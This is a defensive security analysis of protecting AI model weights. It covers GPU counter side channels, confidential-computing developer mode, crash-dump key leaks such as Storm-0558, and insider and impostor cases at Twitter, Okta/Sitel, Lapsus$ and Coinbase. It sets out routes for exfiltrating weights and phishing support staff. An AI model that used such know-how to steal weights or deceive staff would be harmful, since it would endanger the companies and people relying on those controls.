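NVIDIA restricted access to its performance counters in response to *Rendered Insecure* (2018), a paper by Naghibijouybari and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers ran a spying program on a GPU that another program was using, and could infer the size of a layer in that program's neural network from the counters. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues used counters to recover more of a network's structure, including the sequence of its layers.

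Neither team recovered a network's weights from the counters. A counter can show that a kernel read two gigabytes of memory, which is a clue to the size of a layer but not to the values of its weights. A thief needs to know a model's architecture to run it, but stolen weight files usually include the names and sizes of the layers. The architecture might be more valuable to a competitor who wants to copy design choices without stealing the model.

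In both studies, the spy shared a GPU with its target. Large models usually have their GPUs to themselves, so another customer could rarely spy on them this way. An operator with access to the counters would get clearer readings because no second program would interfere. This matters little for the developer's own engineers, many of whom already know the architecture, but it is a reason to deny cloud and vendor staff access to the counters. NVIDIA's newer permissions cover every GPU that a person can already use on the machine, so a company can't use them to give someone access to the counters on only a single faulty GPU.

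### Developer mode

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode hides the GPU's protected memory from the host's administrators and disables the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the counters could otherwise reveal what the GPU is doing. The mode also disables JTAG, a connection that engineers use to test and debug chips.

Other measurements remain available. NVIDIA has added queries for information about protected memory on its Hopper GPUs. CUPTI, a library for building profiling tools, can record when the GPU changes its encryption keys. Each change halts all traffic that uses the old key, and the program can't directly detect the cause. Since CUDA 12.9, NVIDIA has provided a timestamp for each stage of the change, so an engineer can explain the pause without looking at any data.

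NVIDIA offers a mode called CC-DevTools for developers who need the counters. It uses the same encrypted transfers as the full mode, so developers can measure how the encryption affects speed. But it isn't safe for a valuable model. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of technical slides, lists the confidential computing protections as off in this mode.

An administrator can't switch a running GPU to developer mode and then read the weights in its memory. *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, 2023) explains that the change requires a reset, which wipes the memory. To load the model again, the server must request the decryption key from the key service. According to NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in developer mode will fail attestation, so the key service should not release the key.

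This protection works only if someone runs the check. In full mode, the driver accepts no work until attestation software or a person marks the GPU as ready, but in developer mode the GPU is already marked as ready. A service that skips attestation could therefore load its weights onto an unprotected GPU without anyone noticing.

NVIDIA's documents differ on which tools work with confidential computing. NVIDIA (2024) listed the supported tools when it formally released the feature for the H100, and NVIDIA (2025) covered them again in an operations guide.

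| Document | Hardware and mode | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA release notes, February 2024 | One H100 per virtual machine | Nsight Systems traces, CUPTI and GPU crash dumps work, but cuda-gdb does not |
| Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Performance counters are off in full mode and available in developer mode |
| NVIDIA release notes, August 2025 | Eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine | Profiling tools such as Nsight do not work |
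| NVIDIA operations guide, autumn 2025 | Confidential computing in general | Firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems, and timings between GPU events are inaccurate |
| NVIDIA release notes for Nsight Compute 2026.4 | Any confidential computing mode | Nsight Compute can't profile the GPU |

The 2024 release notes and the 2025 guide contradict each other on Nsight Systems, at least for a single H100. NVIDIA may have changed the software, or one document may be describing developer mode without saying so. Gu and colleagues call the system proprietary and difficult to inspect, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. The restriction on Nsight Compute also appears to apply in developer mode, even though NVIDIA created that mode for profiling. This restriction is not new, since an earlier version of NVIDIA's *Known Issues* has the same wording. A company should test each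 tool on its own GPUs and driver version before relying on it for repairs.

The H100's support for crash dumps also creates a security risk, because software inside the virtual machine could save a full dump to a disk that the host can read.

### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. Microsoft kept its signing systems in an isolated environment, and the staff who worked there had passed background checks and signed in with hardware devices.

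In September 2023, Microsoft published a theory of how the key got out. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. The dump should have left out the key, but a timing bug left it in, and Microsoft's systems failed to detect it. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging system on the ordinary corporate network, as was standard procedure. Scans for credentials missed the key there too. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system. Microsoft had no record of the theft because it had not kept its logs long enough.

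Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024, saying it had not found a crash dump that contained the key. It still thought the most likely explanation was that the key had left the signing environment through operational errors and that the hackers had used an engineer's account to find it in a debugging environment. Microsoft had told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate, and the board criticised the company for taking another four months to correct it publicly. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

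The case is therefore weak evidence that crash dumps leak secrets in practice, but better evidence that the risk is realistic, because Microsoft knew its own systems well and considered this route the most probable. A crash dump could also leak a secret from an inference host that uses confidential computing, where the virtual machine's memory may contain the key that decrypts the weights. The dump could include that key even if it were far too small to include the model.

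### Rules for dumps and support bundles

A company should treat a full GPU dump as a copy of the model. Only people with permission to copy the weights should be able to create or open a dump, and the dump should never leave the protected area. The vLLM developers suggest saving dumps to permanent storage because the container, the isolated package in which a program runs, often disappears after a crash. A dump saved this way will also survive when the company wipes the host, so the fleet's software should delete dumps automatically after a fixed period.

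The serving program should start with settings that exclude GPU memory from dumps, and the operating system should block dumps of main memory. Changing either setting should require a second person's approval. Developers can then use the remaining small dumps after software has checked their size and scanned them for keys. The size check is a good way to detect a stolen model, but it can't detect a key, and in Microsoft's theory the scans for keys failed. The program should therefore erase the decryption key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights. If a key may have leaked, the company should replace it and re-encrypt the stored weights, although this doesn't protect an encrypted copy that a thief already has.

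Hardware vendors usually ask for a support bundle before they send an engineer. NVIDIA's standard script for making one, nvidia-bug-report, needs administrator rights. The fleet's software can run the script so no person needs those rights. The software should keep core dumps and any other file type not on an approved list out of the bundle. If the vendor needs a full dump, staff can make one on a test machine with random weights. If the fault appears only with the real weights, the vendor's engineer should examine the dump inside the protected area, accompanied by someone who understands the tools.

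Once a bundle reaches the vendor, the company can no longer control who reads it, so its support contract should say when the vendor must delete it. The company should also record what it sent and who opened each dump, and keep that record for several years, because more than two years passed between the crash in Microsoft's theory and the discovery of the stolen email.

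## Do access rules hold against insiders and impostors? The Twitter cases

Rules about logins and crash dumps protect a model only if the people with access obey them and nobody else can pose as those people. Companies seldom publish what happens when either condition fails, but prosecutors, a New York regulator and Twitter's former head of security have all described how staff at the social network, now called X, could use internal tools to view and change users' accounts. Many people had these tools, and the main restraint on their use was written policy.

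### The Saudi lookups of 2014 and 2015

Ahmad Abouammo handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Twitter gave people in his job a tool called Profile Viewer, which showed any user's email address, phone number and IP address (a number that can reveal roughly where someone is connecting from). In December 2014, Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman (now the Saudi crown prince), met Abouammo and gave him a watch worth about $42,000. About a week later, Abouammo viewed the account of @mujtahidd, an anonymous critic of the royal family, and he viewed it again on six more days over the next ten weeks. Binasaker eventually paid him $300,000, most of it after he had left Twitter. The US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints the lower courts' rulings in Abouammo's case.

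Twitter's security handbook classed email addresses and phone numbers as confidential, and the company required staff to report any gift worth over $100. According to the US Department of Justice's *Defendant Information Relative to a Criminal Action*, Abouammo never reported the watch.

Ali Alzabarah, a second employee, was a site-reliability engineer, the same job that gives people access to inference hosts. He left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the allegations against him. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI's sworn statement of November 2019, Wu alleged that Alzabarah viewed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, including about 5,500 in under twelve hours on June 14, or about one every eight seconds, possibly using bulk searches. Wu also alleged that Alzabarah viewed four accounts on another day, and that about five hours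 later a Saudi official saved notes on the same four people. One note allegedly included a login time more recent than anything Twitter had officially given the Saudi authorities.

A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah's job gave him no reason to look at individual accounts. Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access, meaning he kept a permission from before the rules changed. His access still worked during a month of personal leave, when he continued to look up users from Saudi Arabia.

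Twitter's records showed which accounts each man had opened and when, but Alzabarah kept opening accounts for six months. The New York Times later reported that Twitter had received a warning in late 2015 about Saudi agents grooming an employee, so a tip-off, rather than an alarm on the tool, probably exposed him. When Twitter confronted him on December 2, he said he had been curious. The company took his laptop and suspended him, and he flew out with his family the next morning.

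In August 2022 a federal jury in California convicted Abouammo on six counts: acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying a record. He had created the record, an invoice, upstairs while FBI agents waited in his house. The jury acquitted him of five other fraud counts. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he had passed on what he saw, and relied on the timing of his lookups, contacts and payments. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

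In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the invoice charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and sent the case back to the appeals court. Courthouse News' *Feds lose Supreme Court duel over Twitter-era obstruction probe* reports that this charge was the only one before the justices, so their ruling did not affect the other five convictions.

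### President Trump's account in 2017

In November 2017, a customer-support contractor on his last day at work deactivated President Trump's personal Twitter account. In a letter to Twitter included in *Top Oversight Republican* (2020), from James Comer's office, a Republican congressman called the contractor a disgruntled employee and described the account as deleted, but Twitter had restored it within minutes.

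The contractor didn't need to steal a password or deceive a colleague, because support staff could deactivate accounts and the tool handled the president's like any other. Many companies withdraw a departing worker's permissions when the last shift ends, which would have been too late here. A company could instead withdraw the most powerful permissions when someone gives notice, but it would then have one less person to do the work.

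### The telephone calls of July 2020

By 2020 Twitter had tightened its controls. Wu wrote that since December 2015 it had restricted user information to staff whose duties required it. But the rule did not limit how many people could have access, and a great many needed it for their duties. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid Hack* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that over a thousand staff and contractors could change account settings and hand control to someone else. Comer's letter quotes an estimate of nearly 1,500. Claims Journal (2020) reported Twitter's defence that people had only the tools they needed for their jobs, along with "extensive security training and managerial oversight".

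On July 14 a group of hackers led by a 17-year-old began telephoning Twitter employees. They claimed to be from the company's IT help desk and offered to fix a fault with the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to reach internal systems from home. The story was believable because many employees had recently started working from home and were having trouble with the VPN. According to the official account quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, the caller then sent the employee to a false login page with an address very like the real one. As the employee typed, the hackers entered the same name and password on Twitter's real site. This triggered a request for the employee to confirm the login, and some employees did.

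The first employee the hackers fooled had no access to the account tools. They used that person's login to read Twitter's internal websites, learned who did have access, and called those people. Four employees gave up their credentials in all, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020). Investigators found no evidence that any of them had knowingly helped.

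The hackers first took over accounts with short, desirable names, which they could sell. Then, on the afternoon of July 15, they used the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to promise that anyone who sent bitcoin would get double back. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* reports that the hackers compromised 130 accounts, posted from 45 and collected about $118,000. Some employees had reported the calls as suspicious, but Twitter did not shut the hackers out until 8:41 that evening. The leader later accepted a three-year sentence in Florida, and a British accomplice received five years in New York for this and other crimes.

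New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates cryptocurrency companies in the state, investigated the takeover and published its report that October. It confirmed that more than 1,000 employees had access to the tools and found that access controls and security monitoring were inadequate. Twitter had not had a chief information security officer since December 2019. The department thought physical security keys, or a second employee's approval for powerful actions, could have prevented the takeover.

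Twitter cut the number of people with access immediately after the attack, although this slowed some work, according to the report as quoted in Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, told investors that the company had fallen behind in protecting its employees from this kind of deception and in restricting its internal tools.

### The controls that might have stopped them

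Nobody can rerun these cases with better security, so the next table is a judgement based on how each one happened.

| Control | Saudi lookups | Trump's account | 2020 takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Would have stopped Alzabarah, but perhaps not Abouammo | Only if it excluded this contractor | Unlikely to be enough alone |
| Phishing-resistant keys | No | No | Yes |
| A second approver | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, unless the hackers also controlled the approver's account |
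| A limit on volume | Would have stopped most of Alzabarah's lookups, but none of Abouammo's | No | Would have reduced the damage |
| Removing the function | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reducing the number of people with access works better against dishonest staff than against impostors. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-twenty chance of believing a caller who pretends to be from the help desk. Hackers who can call 1,000 people are almost certain to fool at least one, but even with only 20 people to call, they have a 64% chance. The one-in-twenty figure is invented. A small team can also warn its members more quickly once somebody reports a call. Still, a company that has cut its access list to RAND's limit of 20 should not assume it has dealt with telephone fraud.

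A phishing-resistant key protects against this kind of call. The key is a small device that signs each login request together with the address of the website asking for it. If an employee uses it on a false page, the signature contains the false address and the real site rejects it, even if the employee notices nothing wrong. But callers may then try the real help desk, claim to have lost a key and ask to register a new one, so the help desk needs an identity check that a stranger with a convincing story can't pass. A key also doesn't stop its rightful owner from misusing access. The insiders in the 2015 and 2017 cases would have passed every login check.

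A second approver would have been least likely to stop the Saudi lookups. Abouammo's job included handling complaints from influential people. Binasaker had sent him a file accusing @mujtahidd of breaking Saudi law, and had also complained to Twitter that another account was impersonating a Saudi official. Abouammo could have cited either complaint in a request, and a busy colleague would probably have approved it.

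The two employees could also have approved each other's requests. The earlier calculation for two-party authorization treated each person's honesty as independent, but at Twitter a foreign government reached one employee through the other. Abouammo told the FBI he felt bad about having introduced Alzabarah to Saudi officials. This is only one case, but it is a strong reason not to rely on that calculation against a state.

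A second approver would have been more useful in 2020, though perhaps not as useful as the New York department thought. The hackers had credentials from four employees, at least one of whom had no access to the tools. If two of the others had access, the hackers could have made a request from one account and approved it from the second. Approvers therefore need phishing-resistant keys as well.

A second check stopped most of the hackers' attempts to download users' personal data. CPO Magazine reports that 52 of the 59 requests (88%) failed because Twitter followed up such requests manually. The seven that succeeded were all for accounts without Twitter's verified badge, so staff may have been more careful with famous users.

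Cryptocurrency companies also limited the theft, using controls that the hackers could not reach from inside Twitter. Coinbase and Square blocked transfers worth about $1.35 million to the hackers' addresses, more than eleven times what the hackers collected. An AI company could get the same advantage by giving a separate team control of its egress limit.

A daily limit on lookups would have caught Alzabarah on his busiest day. At 50 a day, 5,502 lookups would have taken him nearly four months. Abouammo would have stayed under the same limit, because a single critic's phone number was valuable by itself and he needed only a handful of lookups.

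Removing a function is the only measure that would have worked in every case, and it is also the hardest for a support department to accept. Twitter could have hidden contact details from Alzabarah without affecting his job. For Abouammo's job, it might have been enough to see whether an email address matched the one on file, without seeing the address on file. Twitter could also have stopped front-line staff from deactivating a head of state's account. But someone at Twitter has to be able to return an account to an owner who has lost control of it, and a thief can abuse that power.

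### Peiter Zatko's disclosures

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became Twitter's head of security after the 2020 attack, made wider allegations in a complaint to three federal agencies in July 2022. He said that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees could reach live systems and users' data, that all engineers could enter the production environment, and that Twitter kept no logs of who went in or what they did there. He called the threat from insiders "virtually unmonitored". Straight Arrow News' *Whistleblower Zatko to Senate* gives a lower figure, about 4,000 employees, from his Senate testimony that September.

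Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies. His claims about production access remain allegations. They are more believable because the New York report, published shortly before he joined, had already criticised Twitter's monitoring, but that report was mainly about the account tools.

Zatko's claim about logs may be true even though prosecutors at Abouammo's trial could list the days on which he had viewed an account. Abouammo used a purpose-built tool that recorded each lookup, while Zatko was describing engineers' direct access to the live systems several years later. An AI company could have the same gap if its control panel records every restart but nobody records what engineers type in a shell.

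According to IAPP's *Twitter whistleblower testifies before US Senate Judiciary Committee*, Zatko also said that Twitter did not know what data it had or where it was, so it could not protect the data and employees needed access to too many systems. Citing an internal survey, he said that engineers properly understood only about 20% of the data they collected. An AI company has an easier job because it has far fewer files to track, but it must find every copy, including any left on a host's disk or in its main memory.

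### From account tools to inference hosts

Profile Viewer displayed personal details because its users needed to see them. Honest and dishonest lookups therefore looked the same, and Twitter could tell them apart only by judging the employee's reasons. By contrast, most repairs to an inference host don't require anyone to read the weights. An engineer who restarts a server or makes a crash dump that excludes the server's memory learns nothing that would help a thief. If the repair tools offer only such commands, a request to read GPU memory is unusual, and an approver has an obvious reason to question it.

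This advantage disappears when an engineer gets a shell with administrator rights. The approver can again judge only whether the engineer's reason is plausible, as a colleague reviewing Abouammo's requests would have had to do. The Twitter cases are therefore better evidence against approving shells than against approving individual commands.

The size of model weights also makes them easier to protect than Twitter's user data. At 100 bytes each, the contact details of 5,502 people would take up about half a megabyte, less than an ordinary crash report, so no practical egress limit would have stopped them from leaving the network. The weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro are more than a million times larger, so an egress limit could protect them.

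However, an AI model is likely to attract more capable thieves than Twitter's user data did. Binasaker's payments and gift came to about $342,000, for information on a few critics. A state that wanted a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars could offer an engineer much more. Alzabarah also had motives besides money. In notes that the FBI found, he wrote that he wanted a permanent position and help with a matter concerning his father, which a credit check would not have revealed. A citizenship rule would have excluded Alzabarah, who was Saudi, but not Abouammo, an American.

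AI companies have adopted some of the protections that Twitter lacked. Anthropic requires a physical key and a second person's approval for access to weights, and almost all of Microsoft's users sign in by methods that resist phishing. Both companies should be much harder to break into the way the hackers did in 2020. Alzabarah's case is more worrying for them, because an engineer on the current rota, with his own key and a real incident to work on, would pass those checks.

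Impostors can also exploit on-call work. A caller at three in the morning can claim to be a colleague whose login has failed during an outage, and the person who answers will be tired and anxious to help. Internal websites that list the rota and explain how to get emergency access would be as useful to such a caller as Twitter's were in 2020. Engineers should be able to hang up and call back on a number from the company directory, even if this prolongs the outage by a minute.

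### Evidence that would show approval rules work

Twitter's cases became public because something went wrong, and Twitter had no second approver for most of what the intruders and employees did. The cases show the danger of going without approval rules, but not how often such rules succeed. A company also can't prove its rules work by reporting that it has had no thefts, because it may have had no thieves or may have failed to notice them, as Twitter did for six months.

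A better test would be for a small security team to submit requests that approvers ought to refuse, without warning them, and count how many get through. Some requests should cite real incidents, as a dishonest engineer would, and some should arrive at night or during an outage. The testers would also have to phone staff while posing as the help desk. If approvers refused all of 100 planted requests, the true share that gets through could still be as high as 3%, by the same reasoning as for Microsoft's 156 incidents. A 1-in-33 chance of success would deter most employees, but a company facing a patient foreign agency might want several hundred tests.

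The company should publish the results, the time approvers spent reading each request, and the figures that Microsoft's announcements left out, such as the refusal rate and the use of emergency access. To test whether approval adds anything to restricted commands, it could give the same planted requests to two groups of approvers. One group would see only a stated reason for an hour of shell access, and the other would see the exact command.

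Such tests measure whether approvers pay attention but reveal little about collusion, because an approver recruited by a foreign agency will refuse the planted requests and approve the agency's real one. Investigators could search past records for signs of collusion, such as pairs of people who approve each other's requests unusually often. They could then have an independent engineer check a random sample of approved sessions for any that don't match the repairs they were supposed to support.

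## Are outsourced support staff a weaker point? Okta, Sitel and Lapsus$

Nearly everyone who misused their access or lost control of it in the Twitter cases was an employee, apart from the contractor who deactivated President Trump's account. But many companies hand support work to outside firms, and some security specialists regard those firms' staff as an easier way in for attackers. This matters to an AI developer because 12 of the 32 people in the earlier staffing example work for the hardware vendor. The January 2022 break-in at the login company Okta is a useful test because Okta, its contractor and a US government panel have all written about it.

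### The break-in at Sitel

Okta sells software that other companies' employees use to sign in to work applications, so its support tools are an attractive target. It hired some of its support engineers through Sykes, an outsourcing firm. Sitel Group's *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach* (2022) says that Sitel, another outsourcing firm, bought Sykes in August 2021 and that the intruders affected only part of the old Sykes network. A buyer takes on computers that its own security staff did not set up, though neither company blamed the purchase for the break-in.

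The intruders got into that network on January 16, 2022. They used compromised credentials, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Dissent (2022) in *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show*. A leaked timeline, apparently from the forensic report that Sitel commissioned, shows them raising their permissions and moving from machine to machine. Okta did not dispute the timeline's authenticity, according to VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach*. ITPro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation* adds that the intruders downloaded hacking tools straight from the web, which good monitoring should have detected.

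IT World Canada reported that the attackers also found a spreadsheet of administrators' passwords named "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx" (LastPass is a program for storing passwords). Sitel denies that the file contained passwords, saying it listed account names and the dates on which passwords had changed.

Okta (2022) reports that the company first noticed a problem at 23:18 UTC on January 20, when an alarm went off because someone had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from a new location. The engineer did not accept the login prompt that followed, so the attempt failed. Within 70 minutes of the alarm, Okta had ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

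The contractor had done the right thing, and Okta's alarm had worked. But the intruders also used a remote desktop program, which lets someone operate one computer from another, to take over a support engineer's computer that was already signed in to Okta. Okta compared this to walking away from a computer in a coffee shop and having a stranger sit down at it. A physical security key would not have stopped them, because it protects the login and the engineer had already logged in.

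### The support engineer's tools

Okta's support engineers did most of their work in an internal program called SuperUser, which gave them limited powers despite its name. According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), engineers could see lists of a customer's users and trigger password resets, but could not choose the new passwords. An intruder would also have needed control of the user's email account to exploit a reset.

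Engineers could not create or delete users, download customer databases or open Okta's source code. They could act inside a customer's account only if the customer's administrator allowed it, similar to the approval Microsoft's Customer Lockbox requires. Outside SuperUser, they had access to support tickets and Okta's Slack.

### Two months of silence

Sitel hired a forensic firm within hours and says it told clients who might be affected on January 21. The investigation lasted until February 28, and Okta received a summary on March 17. Okta's customers still did not know about the breach on March 22, when a group calling itself Lapsus$ published screenshots from the engineer's computer. Okta received the full report nine hours later.

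Okta admitted it should have pressed Sitel harder for information in January and reacted faster to the summary in March. The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition* (2022) describes a significant backlash over the delay. Okta had known about one failed login, but the evidence of the rest of the break-in was on machines that Sitel owned and managed.

Customers learned of the break-in when they did because the intruders wanted attention and published screenshots. Someone who had copied a model's weights for a foreign government would not do that. An AI developer in Okta's position might therefore wait eight weeks for even a summary of its contractor's report, while the thief was already running the model.

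### From 366 customers to two

When the screenshots appeared, Okta made a worst-case estimate by counting every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened with SuperUser during the five days the intruders were in Sitel's network. It went through more than 125,000 log entries and found 366 such customers, about 2.5% of the total. Okta called this figure "overinclusive" because it covered all the legitimate support work in that period. Logs of this kind record what an account did, but they can't show whether its owner or someone else was using it.

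Okta then hired its own forensic firm, and in April Okta (2022) published the firm's conclusions. The intruders had controlled one engineer's workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21, and had opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser during that time. They had also seen some information in Slack and in Jira, a task-tracking program. They had not changed any settings, reset any passwords or acted as a customer. Okta's first count had covered five days, almost 300 times as long as the 25 minutes of actual control.

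The lower figure comes from a firm that Okta paid, and Okta gave the full report only to the customers it initially thought were affected. Those customers also received the SuperUser logs for their own accounts, so they had some means of checking the report.

SuperUser's limits probably prevented a good deal of damage, but support engineers could still trigger password resets, so an intruder using an engineer's computer should have been able to as well. Okta says the intruders couldn't, but doesn't explain why. They might have succeeded with more time.

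The same 25 minutes of access would be far more dangerous on an inference host. An intruder who controlled the computer of an engineer with an open shell and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro twice in that time. If the engineer had only a control panel that drains and restarts hosts, the intruder could disrupt the service but could not copy any weights.

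Okta stopped working with Sitel by March 26. It said it would directly manage every outside device that connects to its support tools, so that it could investigate without waiting for a contractor and report the actual damage instead of the maximum possible. It also said it would reduce what support engineers could see, show customers in their own logs when someone used the support tool, and audit its contractors against new security requirements. Most of these measures would make sense for employees too.

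### How Lapsus$ recruited insiders

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes Lapsus$ as a loose group based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers. The board found no evidence of a link to any state. Lapsus$ and the similar groups the board studied relied heavily on deceiving people, buying stolen passwords and paying insiders, and do not seem to have used previously unknown software flaws.

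On March 10, 2022, Lapsus$ openly advertised for insiders on the messaging service Telegram, where it had tens of thousands of followers. Rapid7's *Cybercriminals' Recruiting Effort Highlights Need for Proper User Access Controls* (2022) says the group wanted people at telecoms, software and gaming companies, call centres and server-hosting firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that the group asked followers for access to their employers' VPNs, or for details of how to reach remote work tools. An on-call engineer's remote login is this kind of access.

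Recruits could hand over their passwords, approve a login prompt that the hackers had triggered, or carry out the hackers' instructions themselves. For telecoms staff, the usual job was a SIM swap, which moves a customer's phone number to a SIM card the hackers control, so that they can receive the login codes that banks and employers send to that number. Lapsus$ offered up to $20,000 a week for SIM swaps. A security researcher told the board that some shop employees had done them for as little as $500 to $1,000.

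The board does not say how many people accepted such offers, and an advertised price may be a boast. Published accounts of the Okta case mention no bribe. The group also failed when a company had added separate protection for its most valuable targets. In one case, the group got into a telecoms company's tools and tried to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Defense Department, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it.

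### Okta in 2023 and Coinbase in 2025

Okta's next serious breach came through one of its own employees. The employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the password of a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, to that Google account. The service account could open customers' support cases. Okta concluded that a hacker had probably got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

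Between September 28 and October 17, 2023, the hacker opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser sessions that customers had sent to help Okta diagnose faults, and these contained tokens that kept a user logged in. The hacker used such tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Okta later found that the hacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of almost everyone who used its support system. The breach illustrates the danger of support bundles, because customers had sent working credentials along with their error records.

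At Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, criminals bribed support agents outside the United States. At least some of the agents worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs in India. They copied customers' names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The criminals wanted this data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. Coinbase counted 69,461 affected people. In May 2025 it refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated that reimbursing customers and repairing the damage would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

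| | Okta, January 2022 | Okta, autumn 2023 | Coinbase, disclosed May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access | A contractor's support engineer | A service account whose password an employee had saved | Overseas support agents, some at a contractor |
| Method | Remote control of a signed-in computer | Stolen password | Bribes |
| Time | 25 minutes | About three weeks | Several months |
| Extent | Two corporate customers | Files of 134 corporate customers, and contact details of nearly all support users | Personal data of 69,461 people |

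In Okta's two cases, the employee's mistake led to more damage than the break-in at the contractor. This is only one comparison, and chance played a part in both cases. Coinbase gives more reason to distrust contractors, but it also shows a limit of narrow tools. The agents had no access to customers' passwords or funds, yet they needed to see personal details to answer calls, and a person can photograph a screen. A terabyte of weights is too large to copy that way, so a narrow tool should protect a model much better than it protected Coinbase's customers.

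AI developers depend on outside firms too. In November 2025 an intruder in Mixpanel's systems exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. Mixpanel had been measuring how people used OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI said the intruder had not entered OpenAI's own systems, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Mixpanel already held the stolen data, so we can learn little from this case about what would happen if a contractor with a login to OpenAI's servers took a bribe.

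### Verizon's figure of 48%

People who consider contractors a weak point often cite the yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, a 60% increase on the year before. The figure had doubled in the previous edition, from 15% to 30%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, all cases in which Verizon confirmed that somebody unauthorised obtained data.

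A third party here can be almost any supplier. The security company SOCRadar lists three kinds of case: an attacker gets in through a flaw in a supplier's software, a supplier loses data it was holding for a customer, or an attacker uses a supplier's connection to reach the customer. Okta's 2022 breach is the third kind, and the Mixpanel case is the second. A hack through a flaw in a firewall the company bought can also count, even if the company has never had a contractor on site.

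Software flaws probably account for much of the total. Verizon found that attackers first got in through them in 31% of breaches, more than through any other method. Misuse of legitimate access accounted for 3%, down from 7% in the previous edition. Bribery is not necessarily becoming rarer, because the number of breaches in the study keeps growing and a bribed agent may be hard to detect. But the figures don't support the idea that dishonest contractors caused the rise in third-party breaches.

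Verizon's summary also divides culprits in each industry into external and internal, with no separate figure for contractors' staff. To interpret such a figure, readers would need to know how much of the work contractors do. Suppose a company has 800 outsourced support agents and 200 of its own, and eight of its ten incidents start with the outsourced agents. Those agents would account for 80% of the incidents, but each would be no riskier than an employee.

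### Pay, computers and oversight

Low pay makes a bribe more tempting. The $20,000 that Lapsus$ offered for a week's work is about 28 weeks' wages at $18 an hour, the starting wage advertised for some of Microsoft's digital escorts, but three and a half weeks' pay for an engineer on $300,000 a year. The board also points out that staff in telecoms shops get little vetting and can move between companies without anyone tracking them.

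This argument applies much less to the people who repair inference hosts. A GPU maker's support engineers are specialists who probably earn about as much as the AI developer's own staff, though a state could still offer them more than they earn. An AI company has more reason to worry about low pay among any outsourced staff who reset its engineers' passwords or guard the building.

The argument about oversight applies to well-paid contractors too. Okta could not examine the computer that the intruders used, because it belonged to Sitel. The board found that many outsourcing firms and their clients had different standards for hiring and supervising staff. It also found that some clients had left these firms out of their security planning. Most contracts did not clearly set out who had to do what after a break-in. In a survey the board cites, only 34% of respondents believed a supplier would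 tell them about a breach.

An outsourcing firm also serves many clients, so a single break-in can expose several of them. The board describes the Okta case as a three-stage attack in which the hackers went through Sitel to Okta to reach Okta's customers. A hardware vendor that supports several AI developers would be an attractive target for the same reason, particularly if its engineers used the same computers and accounts for all of them.

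The argument against bringing support work in-house is that employees are bribed and deceived too. Abouammo was a Twitter employee when he took the watch, and the attackers who reached Twitter's tools in 2020 got in through four employees' credentials. Lapsus$ recruited both employees and contractors. Bringing work in-house also takes time, and it may be impossible for a vendor's closed diagnostic software.

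On this evidence, companies often supervise contractors badly, but it does not show that contractors are less honest or easier to fool. A client can fix much of the poor supervision without replacing anyone. It can require contractors to use computers it manages, record their sessions on its own systems, and require the supplier by contract to report a suspected break-in within hours and hand over the raw logs.

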